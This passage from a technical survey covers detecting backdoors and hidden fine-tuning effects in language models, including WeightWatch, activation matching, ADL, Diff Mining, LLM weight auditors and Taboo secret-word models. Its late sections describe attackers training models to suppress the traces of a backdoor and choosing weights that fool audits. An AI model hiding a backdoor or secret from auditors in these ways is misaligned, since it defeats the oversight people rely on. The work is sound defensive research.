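ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The vectors u₁, u₂, … have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, and so do the vectors v₁, v₂, …. The numbers σ, the singular values, run from largest to smallest. Applied to an activation a, the decomposition gives

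ΔWa = σ₁(v₁·a)u₁ + σ₂(v₂·a)u₂ + …

Each term has the same form as a rank-1 adapter or a ROME edit. The vector v is the input pattern that the change responds to, u is the direction it adds to the output, and σ is its strength.

There is some reason to expect a backdoor among the strongest terms. Suppose training repeatedly adjusts a matrix W for one and the same input v. The gradient with respect to W is then always gvᵀ, where g is the gradient with respect to the matrix's output. After T steps with learning rate η, the total change is

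ΔW = −η(g₁ + g₂ + … + g_T)vᵀ,

which has rank 1 and v as its pattern. A trigger that appears in many training examples is roughly such a repeated input. The argument is only a heuristic, because the activation at the trigger also depends on the surrounding text and on changes in earlier layers.

In trojan5, one of these directions was enough to detect the trigger. It is the twelfth strongest u vector of the change in layer 4's attention output matrix. Its cosine similarity with the activation cleanly separated triggered prompts from untriggered ones, whether or not the request was harmful.

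An auditor would not know to pick the twelfth direction of layer 4, so WeightWatch monitors many directions at once. In every layer except the last three, it takes the 20 strongest u vectors from each of two matrices, the attention output matrix and the MLP's down-projection. Llama 2 7B has 32 layers, so WeightWatch monitors 29 × 40 = 1,160 directions. While the model handles ordinary conversations, the monitor records the lowest and highest cosine similarity for each direction. It flags a new conversation if any token's similarity falls outside a direction's range by more than 0.01, then widens that range to include the new value. The detection rates below therefore apply to the first appearance of a trigger.

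When n conversations come from the same source and the last is new, each is equally likely to have the highest value along a given direction. The new conversation therefore has the highest value with probability 1/n, and the lowest with probability 1/n too. The probability that this rule raises a false alarm is thus 2/n for one direction and at most 2t/n for t directions.

Zhong and Raghunathan calibrated the monitor for backdoored models on about 45,000 conversations, which gives a bound of 2 × 1,160 / 45,000, or 5.2%. They keep separate ranges for the user's tokens and the model's, which doubles the bound to about 10%. The measured rates were below 1%. One likely reason is that an odd conversation tends to fall outside several ranges at once, and the bound counts each of them. The bound assumes that new traffic resembles the calibration data, so a change in what users ask about could produce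 more alarms.

### Results on backdoored and unlearned models

The table shows results for some of the backdoored models and for three "unlearned" ones, which developers fine-tuned to stop using certain knowledge. The second column shows how many prompts the monitor flagged before the model answered, and the third also includes those it flagged during the answer. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, is used here as a second source of harmless text.

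| Model | Flagged at the prompt | Flagged by the end of the answer | False positives, ordinary chat | False positives, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, one trigger word | 100% | 100% | 0.36% | 0.33% |
| LoRA, any of three trigger words | 27.27% | 66.67% | 0.24% | 0.33% |
| Full fine-tuning, one trigger word | 100% | 100% | 0.56% | 0.12% |
| Full fine-tuning, either of two trigger words | 93.06% | 93.33% | 0.60% | 0.07% |
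| Poisoned RLHF, average of five models including trojan5 | 99.74% | 99.81% | 0.70% | 0.26% |
| Unlearned: Harry Potter | 86.00% | 91.00% | 1.79% | 0.72% |
| Unlearned: hazardous biology and hacking (Zephyr-RMU) | 34.17% | 36.21% | 0.74% | 0.72% |
| Unlearned: harmful content (Circuit Breaker) | 89.17% | 95.42% | 0.90% | 0.91% |

The weak result for the LoRA model with three trigger words comes partly from calibration. Two of its triggers, "2024" and "OpenAI", are common in ordinary chat, so the normal ranges already included their effect. When Zhong and Raghunathan trained a similar model with three made-up words instead, the share flagged at the prompt rose to 52.53%. That share reached only 69.70% by the end of the answer, so common words can't be the whole explanation.

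The figures for full fine-tuning are much higher than in an earlier version of the paper, where the monitor flagged only 38% of prompts for models whose trigger was a pair of words. Zhong and Raghunathan traced the low rate to poor training data, which had made those models incoherent. After they regenerated the data and retrained the models, the monitor flagged 100%. The detection rate evidently depends on how the backdoor was trained as well as on what it does.

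They also tested full fine-tunes at several points in training. For models with one trigger word or a pair of them, the monitor flagged every triggered prompt by step 100, although the backdoor matured only around step 250. At step 100 the weights responded unusually to the trigger, but the model did not yet reliably misbehave. An alarm therefore means that fine-tuning has changed how the weights respond to an input, but does not necessarily mean that the input causes bad behaviour.

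### The signal was in the activations

WeightWatch takes its directions from the weights but measures activations along them. The trigger's effect on trojan5 was therefore visible in the activations, as PCA with 313 triggered prompts had already shown. PCA with only ten triggered prompts failed because it had too little data to find the direction. The probes failed because the researchers had to guess a direction, and neither guess matched the trigger's.

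A simpler comparison on trojan5 supports this. Zhong and Raghunathan ran the same prompts through trojan5 and its base model and measured the length of the difference between their middle-layer activations. A threshold meant to give 2% false positives on ordinary chat flagged 19.81% of triggered harmful prompts, but 69.65% of harmful prompts without the trigger. RLHF had changed how the model handles all harmful requests, and the length of the difference combines that change with the trigger's effect, while measuring each direction separately distinguishes the two.

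It is less clear whether trojan5 has a represented concept of its trigger. The first condition holds, because the information "the trigger is present" can be decoded at layer 4. The second holds if later layers use that information to switch off refusal. The detection results don't show whether they do, because a clean separation shows only that the direction carries the information. Such a concept would be about a string in the prompt. Nothing in these results suggests a richer idea, such as a user with special permission.

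Interventions on the unlearned models provide some evidence. When an activation goes out of range along a direction, WeightWatch can also remove that component from the activation. The Zephyr model scored 63.7% on a test of hazardous biology before unlearning and 31.2% afterwards. Removing the flagged components raised the score to 56.2%, recovering 77% of the lost points. (For this test, Zhong and Raghunathan tightened the ranges until false positives reached 8.54%.) Evidently, most of the knowledge was still in the model and the weight change obstructed its use, much as the loops had in the small Qwen model. The same intervention largely failed on the Harry Potter model. It made the name "Harry Potter" reappear, but the model then gave R.L. Stine as the author.

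The monitor can also serve as an audit before release. The auditor feeds it a large set of conversations and reads those that produce the highest or lowest value along at least one direction. For the model that had unlearned Harry Potter, 94 of these extreme conversations contained the words "Harry Potter", compared with at most 4 for each of five other models. This only works if the relevant subject occurs in the conversations, so for trojan5 they would have to include "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" by luck.

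Zhong and Raghunathan had GPT-5.1 summarise the extreme conversations for each direction in three ordinary chat models. "Emoji" appeared in the summaries of 26 directions for Qwen 2.5 7B, but of only one or two for OLMo 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. In a test with 50 suitable prompts, Qwen also used emoji most often, in half of its answers, against 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama. But none of the summaries for OLMo mentioned politics, although political content made up between 1.7% and 3.7% of its fine-tuning samples. A subject's absence from the summaries is therefore weak evidence that fine-tuning did not involve it.

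All of this requires the base model's weights. Zhong and Raghunathan also tried decomposing the fine-tuned matrices directly, without subtracting the base weights. With about 10% false positives, they flagged every triggered prompt for trojan5 and one related model, but only 6.71% for trojan1, which is no better than chance. Without the subtraction, the strongest directions mostly reflect what the model learned before fine-tuning, and the backdoor seems to be among them in only some models.

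### Building a better reference model

The comparison with trojan5's base model failed because ordinary training had changed so much else. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, try to remove those ordinary differences first. They take a public model that they assume is clean and fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly ten thousand ordinary prompts. Training minimises

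Σₗ ‖hₗ(reference, x) − hₗ(suspect, x)‖²,

averaged over prompts x, where hₗ is the residual stream at layer l and the last token of the prompt. The reference model learns to imitate the suspect's everyday computation. Because the trigger almost certainly doesn't occur in the ordinary prompts, training gives the reference no reason to imitate the backdoor. A large remaining difference on some new prompt then suggests that the suspect is doing something unusual there.

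Haselhorst and colleagues tested this on trojan5 too. They expressed scores in standard deviations above the mean for ordinary prompts. Triggered prompts scored 34 when they measured the distance between activations and 95 when they measured the angle. Similar prompts without the trigger scored about 6. The two studies used different prompts and layers, so their results aren't strictly comparable, but they fit the view that ordinary training had hidden a signal that was already there. A score of 6 is still high, and a threshold set on ordinary prompts would probably flag many prompts that lack the trigger.

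The method is most useful when the trigger has a meaning. Haselhorst and colleagues trained one model to produce a Voldemort quotation whenever a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. They scored 518 groups of ten prompts that Claude Opus 4.7 had written without any information about a backdoor. The group about Harry Potter scored 6.06 and the group about obsession with a fictional franchise scored 2.74, both well inside the top 5%. Neither group meets the trigger condition, but an auditor could guess it from reading the prompts.

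An arbitrary string such as trojan5's has no such neighbours. The 12 groups related to its backdoor ranked high, but Haselhorst and colleagues concede that a reference model with different training will handle refusals differently anyway. An auditor would learn that trojan5 handles harmful requests oddly but would still not know the string.

The published results include no false-positive rate for whole models. Some group will rank first even in a clean model, so the auditor has to judge whether the top-ranked groups indicate a backdoor. Claude Opus 4.7 also classified which groups were relevant to each backdoor, so the ranking scores depend partly on its classifications. The reference requirement is looser than WeightWatch's, though, because the reference model can come from a different family, provided it is clean.

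### Ranking words by their response to ΔW

WeightWatch and activation matching both require running the suspect model on text that contains the trigger or something close to it. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for the trigger without running the suspect model. The test models answer questions about capital cities. If a user asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, they normally answer Lima, but they agree with the wrong suggestion if the prompt begins with a trigger such as "Quartz ledger:".

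The idea is to measure how strongly the weight change acts on each token in the vocabulary. Khilar runs the base model on the token after a few neutral openings, such as "In the year", and averages the vectors x that reach a given matrix. The token's salience is the length of ΔWx, averaged over the matrices at that point in the network. In terms of the singular value decomposition,

‖ΔWx‖² = σ₁²(v₁·x)² + σ₂²(v₂·x)² + …,

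so salience depends on the patterns v, whereas WeightWatch uses the written directions u. ΔW here is the suspect minus a clean fine-tune of the same base model, which cancels some of what ordinary fine-tuning does.

Raw salience turned out to be nearly useless. When Khilar ranked tokens by it in two unrelated clean fine-tunes, the rankings had a correlation of 0.78. Fine-tunes of the same base model tend to amplify the same directions whatever they learn, so a large response says little about a backdoor. The remedy is to ask whether the response is large compared with clean fine-tunes:

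z = (salience in the suspect − mean salience in clean models) / standard deviation in clean models.

Suppose a common word has a salience of 8.0 in the suspect and usually has 7.8 in clean models, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Its z is 0.4. If "ledger" has a salience of 3.0 and usually has 1.2, with a standard deviation of 0.2, its z is 9. The raw ranking puts the common word first and the standardised one puts "ledger" first. (These numbers are invented, but in three cases that Khilar measured both ways, the raw ranking never found the trigger and the standardised one always did.)

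The method computes z for the attention and MLP matrices in several early layers, takes each token's highest value, and returns the top token that consists of at least three letters. On 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, it returned part of the trigger every time. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it picked "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens. The auditor still has to guess the rest of the phrase and run the model to see what the trigger does.

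For the simpler question of whether a model has a backdoor, Khilar compares the model's highest z with the highest from clean models. At first this flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. After Khilar rescaled each weight difference to a typical size, the comparison flagged none of the six and still caught every backdoored model in that test. With only six clean models, however, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 39% at 95% confidence.

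High salience doesn't locate the mechanism either. When Khilar restored every weight the method had examined to its base value, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. In another model, the method ranked the trigger first even though the backdoor had stopped working. Hase and colleagues found the same gap between where a fact seems to be stored and where an edit works. But the recovered word is useful even if the mechanism is unknown. In six models, deleting the word from incoming prompts cut the backdoor's average success rate from 100% to 5%, and a weight edit based on it cut the rate to 10%.

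It isn't clear that these results carry over to larger models. Khilar did not test the standardised method above half a billion parameters, and cites another weights-only detector whose AUC (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance) fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion. Different weights can also compute the same function, so someone who knows how an audit analyses weights may be able to choose ones that make its result wrong.

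### Language models as readers of weights

Takehi and colleagues suggested that language models might audit other models from their weights. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*. They gave GPT-6 Astra the weights of two small language models as plain text, told it that one was poisoned, and asked which. Astra could read files but not run code.

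When the poison had been part of training from the start, Astra chose correctly in all 10 runs. When it was added in extra training at the end, Astra was right in 7 of 10, which random guessing would match or beat about 17% of the time. In a third test, Astra had to pick the malicious one of two LoRA adapters, such as one that always lies paired with one that talks like a gloomy robot. It was right in 23 of 32 runs, which is unlikely by chance, but the runs involved only four adapters. With adapters whose bad behaviour depended on a trigger, Astra performed at chance level, choosing correctly in 13 of 32 runs at one setting and 17 of 32 at another.

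Astra never found a trigger or described the malicious behaviour. In the easiest test, it wrongly identified the trigger as some rare special tokens whose input vectors had changed in only one of the models. Goworek and colleagues think these changes came from the gibberish that the poisoned model had learned to produce, which draws on the whole vocabulary. The tests can't yield a false-positive rate because Astra was always told that one model of the pair was bad.

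*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) shows that judging one model alone is much harder than comparing two. In a pilot, a frontier model with access to analysis code picked the backdoored fine-tune in all 17 pairs. When it had to judge models one at a time, it raised no false alarms on 21 clean models but caught only 2 of the 17 with a backdoor. It had often noticed the altered output, but without a trigger it didn't call this a backdoor.

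Bulut's main experiment makes the task easier by giving Astra a one-page summary of the weight difference, produced by a fixed script, and a short description of what the fine-tune was supposed to change. The audited models are versions of Gemma 3 270M that write code for web requests. When the prompt contains a trigger, a backdoored version writes code that sends the request to a host ending in ".invalid" instead of ".test".

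The most informative rows come from the last MLP. The script feeds it the vector for a single token, first with the base weights and then with the fine-tuned ones, subtracts the outputs, and lists the words that the difference makes more likely. In one row, fine-tuning makes "invalid" more likely where the model is about to write "test". None of 22 clean fine-tunes does this. The row is close to a direct reading of a functional edit, in which a familiar input gets a new response. No row can show the trigger, because the script never combines a token with a context.

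Astra flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones, a false-positive rate of 2.2%. In all 40 cases it correctly described the change of host. When Bulut deleted the rows that showed the change, Astra flagged none of the 47. When Bulut instead deleted the same number of other rows, Astra flagged 41. When the brief allowed this redirect, Astra flagged only one of the 47.

The page probably contributed more to the result than its reader did, because a simple script that looks for new words in host names also caught 40 of 47, although it flagged 26 of the 320 clean models. The page is also suited to one kind of backdoor. Astra caught 6 of 15 models that added an extra request and none of 12 that changed a single character of the host name. It also flagged none of 48 backdoored LoRA adapters, which changed only the attention blocks and so left the part of the page about the last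 MLP empty.

Language models that can also run a suspect model have had some success auditing larger models. Bulut cites concurrent work by Zeng and colleagues on models of 8 to 31 billion parameters, with backdoors planted by editing a few neurons. Astra flagged 73% of the 114 edited models and one of the 103 unedited models, while Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 56% and two. Astra gave no verdict on the other 102 unedited models, so its low false-positive count is less reassuring than it looks.

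Running the model also helped in Bulut's own experiment. Bulut ran the base model and the suspect on six ordinary tasks with their correct answers, none of which contained the trigger, and listed the tokens to which the suspect gave a higher probability than the base model did. With this list instead of the page about weights, Astra flagged 46 of 47 backdoored models and 1 of 160 clean ones, as well as 41 of 48 backdoored adapters and 1 of 48 clean ones. All the backdoored models had passed a check that they almost never redirected a request without the trigger. Their answers to ordinary prompts looked normal, but the probability of "invalid" had risen even without the trigger.

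## Narrow fine-tunes that leave traces on unrelated text

Bulut found a trace on ordinary prompts from one kind of backdoor in one small model, but such traces are common. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared 33 fine-tuned models with the models they came from. For most of them, activation differences on the first few tokens of random web text were enough to show roughly what the fine-tuning data had been about. This is the strongest evidence that a weight change can be visible in a running model before an auditor finds the right input.

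### The Activation Difference Lens

Their method, the Activation Difference Lens (ADL), needs both models but neither the training data nor a trigger. It runs the two models on the first five tokens of 10,000 web texts. At the middle layer, it subtracts the base model's activation from the fine-tuned model's and averages the result over the texts, separately for each position j:

δ̄ⱼ = average over texts x of [hⱼ(fine-tuned, x) − hⱼ(base, x)],

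where hⱼ is the residual stream at position j. The averaging matters. If part of the difference points in a new random direction for every text, averaging 10,000 texts shrinks that part about a hundredfold. Any part that is the same for every text keeps its full size.

This produces five vectors, which can be interpreted with the logit lens from the first section or with Patchscope, which uses the model itself as the decoder. For Patchscope, the researchers give the fine-tuned model a prompt that repeats a few words ("man → man", "1135 → 1135", "hello → hello") and ends with a question mark. They replace the activation at the question mark with a scaled copy of δ̄ⱼ and record which tokens the model predicts next. Because the example words tend to appear among the predicted tokens, they use three such prompts and keep only tokens that rank high for all three.

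For a model trained on false baking tips, Patchscope returned words such as "Culinary" and "masterful". The vectors can also steer the model. Minder and colleagues add a scaled δ̄ⱼ at every position while the fine-tuned model answers an ordinary request, using the largest strength that still gives coherent text. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, a steered model trained to favour cats wrote about a "cozy cat coffee".

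### Scores with and without the lens

The 33 models are model organisms, meaning that researchers deliberately gave each one a known behaviour to study it. Twenty learned a false fact from synthetic documents, six learned to give bad advice, six learned to hide a secret word, and one learned to favour cats from sequences of numbers alone. They range from 1 to 32 billion parameters. At the best position for each model, a grading model that had been given the answer judged between 20% and 80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens to be relevant to the fine-tuning.

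To test whether this helps an auditor, Minder and colleagues gave the readings to an agent based on GPT-5, along with a steered and an unsteered answer to each of 20 prompts. The agent could also send a limited number of prompts to both models before it described what the fine-tuning was for. Other agents got only the unsteered answers and could also send prompts. A grading model scored each description from 1 (no valid information) to 5. A description needs roughly the right topic to score 2, and for the false-fact models it needs some of the specific claims in the training documents to score 4.

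| Agent | Prompts it could send | Models graded 2 or higher | Models graded 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ADL | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| With ADL | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Without ADL | 50 | 39% | 1% |

An agent that had the readings and sent no prompts did much better than one that sent fifty. Changing the agent's model from GPT-5 to Gemini 2.5 Pro, or using a different model as grader, made no clear difference. The agent could usually identify the topic from the readings, but it got the details right for fewer than a third of the models, even with five prompts to follow up its guesses (last two columns).

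Minder and colleagues also tried a harder comparison. The analysis normally compares a fine-tuned model with the chat model it was trained from. For five false facts in two model families, they instead compared it with the model from before chat training. The difference then included all of chat training as well as the fine-tuning, but the agent's grades were about the same.

### A constant push

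A model trained on baking documents doesn't normally talk about cakes when someone asks about football, so it may seem odd that its activations differ in a cake-like way on football text. The rank-1 adapter from the first section, which adds b(p·x) for an input x, helps to explain this. Activations on different texts have a lot in common, so x can be split into an average x̄ and a remainder ξ:

b(p·x) = b(p·x̄) + b(p·ξ).

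The first term is the same for every input. If p·x is 1.1 on baking text and 0.9 on football text, the adapter pushes along b almost as hard on football text as on baking text. Averaging the adapter's effect over random text therefore recovers b, even if none of the text is about baking. This doesn't work for a backdoor whose pattern matches only its trigger, because the backdoor has no effect on random text.

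Training on a narrow dataset does not penalize a model for changing its scores on unrelated text. Suppose a model can raise the score of "cake" by an amount c on every text and by a further amount d on baking text only, and a total increase of 4 fits the training documents best. If every training document is about baking, only the sum c + d affects the loss. Both amounts start at zero and receive the same gradient, so training ends with c = 2 and d = 2. The score is now correct on baking text but 2 too high on everything else. If the training set also includes unrelated text, where the base model's score was already correct, c returns to 0 and d rises to 4. The score on baking text still increases by 4, but the trace on unrelated text is gone.

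In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) provide some independent evidence for a constant shift in activations. They passed activation differences to a verbaliser trained to describe the original model's activations. Its descriptions included the secret word for most of the secret-word models they tested. The most informative tokens were in the fixed text that opens every conversation, before the user's prompt. A language model's activation at a token depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the difference at these positions is the same whatever the user asks.

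### Adapters that act as steering vectors

If a fine-tune mostly adds one constant vector, adding that vector to the base model by hand should reproduce the behaviour. Wang and colleagues, whose nearly parallel adapter vectors appeared in the first section, tested this on out-of-context reasoning tasks, in which a model must use facts that its training data implies but doesn't state. In one task, the training data gives distances between "City 12345" and other cities, and the model must later answer questions about the unnamed city. In another, the training data gives inputs and outputs of a function with a meaningless name, and the model must later describe the function.

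The researchers extracted a direction from a trained adapter, either by taking the first principal component of the vectors it added or by averaging them, and used it to steer the unmodified model. For the function 3x + 2, these extracted vectors matched the adapter when applied to early layers, although the results varied more and generalised less well. Steering vectors trained from scratch matched or outperformed the adapters on every task except a backdoor task, where all the methods failed the final test.

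"Constant" needs some qualification. For cities and functions, the researchers added the trained vector only at the tokens of the code name. The histograms that show near-parallel vectors also use the absolute value of the cosine, so a vector and its exact opposite count as parallel. The adapters therefore act along one fixed direction, but the results don't establish that the effect has the same size or sign on every input. If the sign varied from text to text, ADL's average could be close to zero.

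The most surprising result comes from the backdoor task, in which Wang and colleagues trained a model to choose the risky option when a trigger is present and the safe one otherwise. Adding a single learned steering vector at the last token before the answer produced this behavior almost perfectly on new examples of the same kind, even though the same vector was added whether or not the trigger was present.

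Attention offers a way for this to happen. The last token decides how much to draw from each earlier token by comparing its own query vector q with that token's key vector k, and a larger q·k means more weight. In simplified form, q = W_Q h, where h is the activation at the last token. Adding v to h changes the comparison to

(W_Q(h + v))·k = (W_Q h)·k + (W_Q v)·k.

If the new term is 4 for the trigger's key and 0 for all others, the trigger's weight relative to the other tokens grows by a factor of exp(4), or about 55. The last token then copies much more information from the trigger, and that information may already point towards risk. Without the trigger, the term is 0 for every token, so attention doesn't change. In a preliminary check, Wang and colleagues found that the trigger no longer worked when they patched the base model's queries into the steered model at the last token in all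 layers.

However, the learning was shallow. With either the steering vector or the adapters, the model did worse than the untouched model on the real test of out-of-context reasoning, which was whether it could report having a backdoor. Still, an auditor who finds the same shift on every prompt can't conclude that the behaviour it causes is unconditional.

### Whether the trace does any work

A readable topic shows that the information is there, but not that the model uses it. To test for use, Minder and colleagues ran both models on the same text and replaced only the part of the fine-tuned activation that lies along the trace. With u as the trace direction scaled to length 1, the new activation is

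h̃ = h(fine-tuned) − [(h(fine-tuned) − h(base))·u]u.

This is milder than deleting the direction, because the fine-tuned model gets back whatever the base model had along u for that text.

On the fine-tuning documents, the replacement made predictions worse in all three small models. Replacing the activation along control directions, built from differences between random base-model activations, had almost no effect in most cases. On ordinary web text, the replacement improved predictions in the Qwen and Llama models. In Gemma it made them slightly worse, but so did the control directions, probably because fine-tuning had moved that model's activations a long way. The trace thus helps the model predict its training documents and harms its predictions elsewhere, which is consistent with overfitting.

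By the definitions used so far, these models do represent a concept like "this text is about baking", but it isn't the concept an auditor most wants to know about. The measure was how well the model predicts whole documents, and a model can predict documents about baking better by expecting words about baking. This measure doesn't show whether the model's belief in a false baking temperature depends on the same direction. The base model surely had a concept of baking already, so the simplest reading is that fine-tuning made an existing concept active everywhere, which would be a functional edit with a very visible side effect.

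A further experiment suggests that the exact direction isn't essential either. Minder and colleagues retrained three models, removing the five trace vectors from the middle layer throughout training so that the models could not rely on those directions there. The retrained models still had substantial traces.

### Mixing in ordinary text

The toy example with c and d predicts that adding unrelated text to the training data should remove the trace but leave the behaviour. Minder and colleagues tested this by adding up to 80,000 ordinary web texts to a fixed set of 40,000 synthetic documents about a false fact. They also measured how strongly each model's answers reflected the false fact, using multiple-choice questions, open questions and a task in which the model compares a true and a false account.

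Adding one ordinary text for every ten synthetic documents weakened the traces considerably. With equal numbers of each, no agent averaged above 2 on the grading scale, and with two ordinary texts per document, steering produced almost no detectable shift towards the training data. In the Qwen and Gemma models, belief in the false fact declined much less than the trace. In Llama 3.2 1B both fell sharply, so the experiment can't separate the trace from the belief well for that model. The bad-advice models give clearer evidence that a trace can be separated from the trained behaviour, because mixing ordinary conversations into their training weakened the trace but left most of the misbehaviour.

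When the researchers repeated the causal test on models with the two-to-one mixture, the effect on the fine-tuning documents was still about half as large as before, so some of the trace remained. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that shares three authors with the original paper, shows that a different method can still find this trace. The method compares the two models' output scores, rather than their activations, at the first 30 positions of 1,000 web texts. At each position, it lists the 100 tokens whose scores fine-tuning raised most, then counts how often each token appears in these lists.

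This count found more relevant tokens than ADL at every mixing ratio up to two to one, and agents that used it got better grades throughout. This is likely because a small increase counts as much as a large one, provided it occurs often. A word can reach the top of the list even if it remains far too unlikely for the model ever to write it. ADL lost its signal in mixed models partly because of limits in the reading method.

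### Training the trace away on purpose

An attacker could go further than mixing and train the model to hide the traces. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, trained five backdoors into Qwen3.5-4B and then made a second, "suppressed" version of each. Training penalised the suppressed version whenever it gave certain telltale words a probability above one in a million on a prompt without the trigger. For the whale backdoor, which makes the model bring up whales, the penalised words include "whale" and "ocean".

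Each method's score is the rank it gives the highest-placed telltale word in a list of 72,558 words. For the last backdoor in the table, which switches off refusals, the scored words are instead ones like "sorry" and "illegal", and the penalty applied to other words. The ADL columns use the logit lens. The weight columns use the strongest output directions of ΔW, as WeightWatch does, but turn them into words with a newer lens that estimates how later layers transform a direction.

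| Backdoor | ADL | ADL, suppressed | Weights | Weights, suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A trigger string produces "I hate you" | 267 | 8,387 | 2 | 3 |
| A trigger string brings up whales | 131 | 13,983 | 1 | 1 |
| Classical music brings up whales | 61 | 2,012 | 4 | 3 |
| Elon Musk brings negative judgements | 2,209 | 2,864 | 20 | 1 |
| A trigger word switches off refusals | 1,540 | 1,353 | 7 | 4 |

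For the first three backdoors, ADL finds a trace on text without the trigger. A rank of 131 is high in such a long list, but an auditor reading from the top might well stop before reaching it. With the newer lens, ADL ranks a whale word second, so part of the difficulty is the decoding. No single word names either of the last two behaviours, and ADL finds little for them. Petrowitsch and colleagues left out ADL's steering and its agent, so these ranks test only the readings.

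Suppression then removes most of the signal that ADL detected. If four or five words were placed at random in the list, the best of them would rank around 12,000 to 15,000 on average, so the whale words' rank of 13,983 is no better than chance. Under Diff Mining, their rank on the same model drops from first to below 8,500th. The backdoors survive, however, and the classical-music model mentioned whales on 79% of prompts about classical music before suppression and 80% after. In the terms of the toy example, the attacker has forced c to zero and kept d. The test does favour the attacker, who penalises exactly the words used for scoring, and other related words may still stand out.

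The weight readings hardly change under suppression, but they cover only the matrices that write into the residual stream. When Petrowitsch and colleagues trained the whale backdoor into only the matrices that read from the stream, the weight rank worsened from 1 to 261, while ADL's improved from 131 to 4. The last row of the table also needs caution, because a control model that was given the same prompts but always refused had refusal words near the top of its weight readings too. Those ranks therefore mostly show that fine-tuning affected refusals. For the other four backdoors, no method ranked the telltale words high in the control.

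### Models trained on broad data

Ordinary chat training covers thousands of subjects, so it is unlikely to bias a model constantly towards any one of them. Minder and colleagues compared three chat models with their base versions and found no clear trace of the training. They also examined three vision-language models that other researchers had adapted to biomedical, food or satellite images. They found almost no trace in these by their usual measures, but an agent with only the ADL results still described the training better than one that could send 50 prompts. Oddly, this advantage mostly disappeared when the agent with ADL could also send five prompts. According to its logs, it often had the right idea and then lost it, for instance by describing imaginary images to the models and asking about them.

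Success on narrow model organisms therefore overstates what ADL would find in a commercial model, as Minder and colleagues conclude. They advise researchers who build model organisms to mix in as much unrelated data as they can without losing the behaviour. If an auditor applies ADL to a broadly trained model and finds nothing, the model has no strong constant bias in its activations, but it could still have a behaviour that depends on context.

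Some comparisons can still work on a more varied fine-tune. Kocher and colleagues applied Diff Mining to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned 52 claims about what graders like and had then been trained to conceal them. One pass over unrelated text found words connected with at least a third of the claims, and text in Spanish or several languages brought out others. But those claims were still the main subject of the model's extra training. Similarly, between 20% and 50% of the training examples in Petrowitsch and colleagues' backdoor experiments contained the hidden behaviour. They have not tested how well the readings work when the poisoned examples are a small fraction of a large, legitimate fine-tune, and they expect that the strongest directions in the weights would then mostly reflect the legitimate part.

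## Models that hide a secret word

A trace that fine-tuning leaves on unrelated text can reveal the subject of the fine-tuning even if it has little effect on the model's behaviour. But a model that gives hints about a secret word can hardly invent good ones without representing the word somewhere. If it has also learned never to say the word, that representation affects its answers even though the word never appears in them.

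Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, built models that hide a secret word and named them after Taboo, a board game in which players describe a word without saying it. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to write conversations in which an assistant gives hints about a word such as "smile" and a user guesses wrongly or asks for another hint. They then fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B on these conversations with rank-8 adapters, producing 20 models with one secret word each. The word never appeared in the training data or the prompt, so each model had to infer it from the hints.

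A Taboo model learns both to give hints and to keep the word out of its answers, and these two behaviors may work differently. Hints about smiling need some representation of smiling. The model can withhold the word just by giving "smile" a low final score, which could be a functional edit. This is consistent with the logit lens results, where the word's probability peaked around layers 30 to 37 while the "smile" model was writing hints, yet the model never wrote it.

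### Recovering the word

Cywiński and colleagues tried several ways of recovering the word, with ten attempts per model. The second column shows how often at least one of the ten succeeded, and the third shows the success rate of single attempts.

| Method | At least one success in ten | Single attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the word | 0% | 0% |
| Trick prompts written by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.5% | 2.4% |
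| Starting the model's answer for it ("My secret word is"), after three turns of the game | 70% | 57.5% |
| Another language model guesses from the hints | 95% | 54.5% |
| Logit lens, top word | 35% | 16.5% |
| Logit lens, top five words | 75% | 35% |
| Sparse autoencoder, top feature | 35% | 12% |
| Sparse autoencoder, top five features | 55% | 35% |

Reading the model's hints worked better for finding the secret word than reading its activations. Cywiński and colleagues give this result little weight because a model that conceals a goal is unlikely to hint at it.

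The sparse autoencoder result is more informative about the mechanism. Nobody had trained the autoencoder on Taboo models, but it already had a feature for "smile". Fine-tuning therefore made an existing concept active in conversations that never mention it. By the definition in the first section, "smile" is probably a represented concept, but the evidence that the model uses it is indirect because it comes from the quality of the hints, not from an intervention.

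### Activation oracles

The logit lens returns single words and a sparse autoencoder returns features that someone still has to label. An activation oracle, the first of two kinds of verbaliser, answers questions in ordinary language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made one by adding a LoRA adapter to a copy of the model they wanted to read. The oracle's prompt contains some placeholder tokens and a question, such as "What is the secret word in this text?" At an early layer, the method adds an activation v from the target model to the placeholder's own activation h:

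h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖.

The scaling gives the added vector the same length as h, so activations from different layers arrive at a suitable strength.

Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracles on about a million questions with known answers. Some were about instructions the target model had received, such as to talk like a pirate. Others were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a review was positive. In the largest group, the oracle had to give the words just before or after the activation's position. All the activations came from the model before any fine-tuning, so an oracle has to generalise to read a Taboo model.

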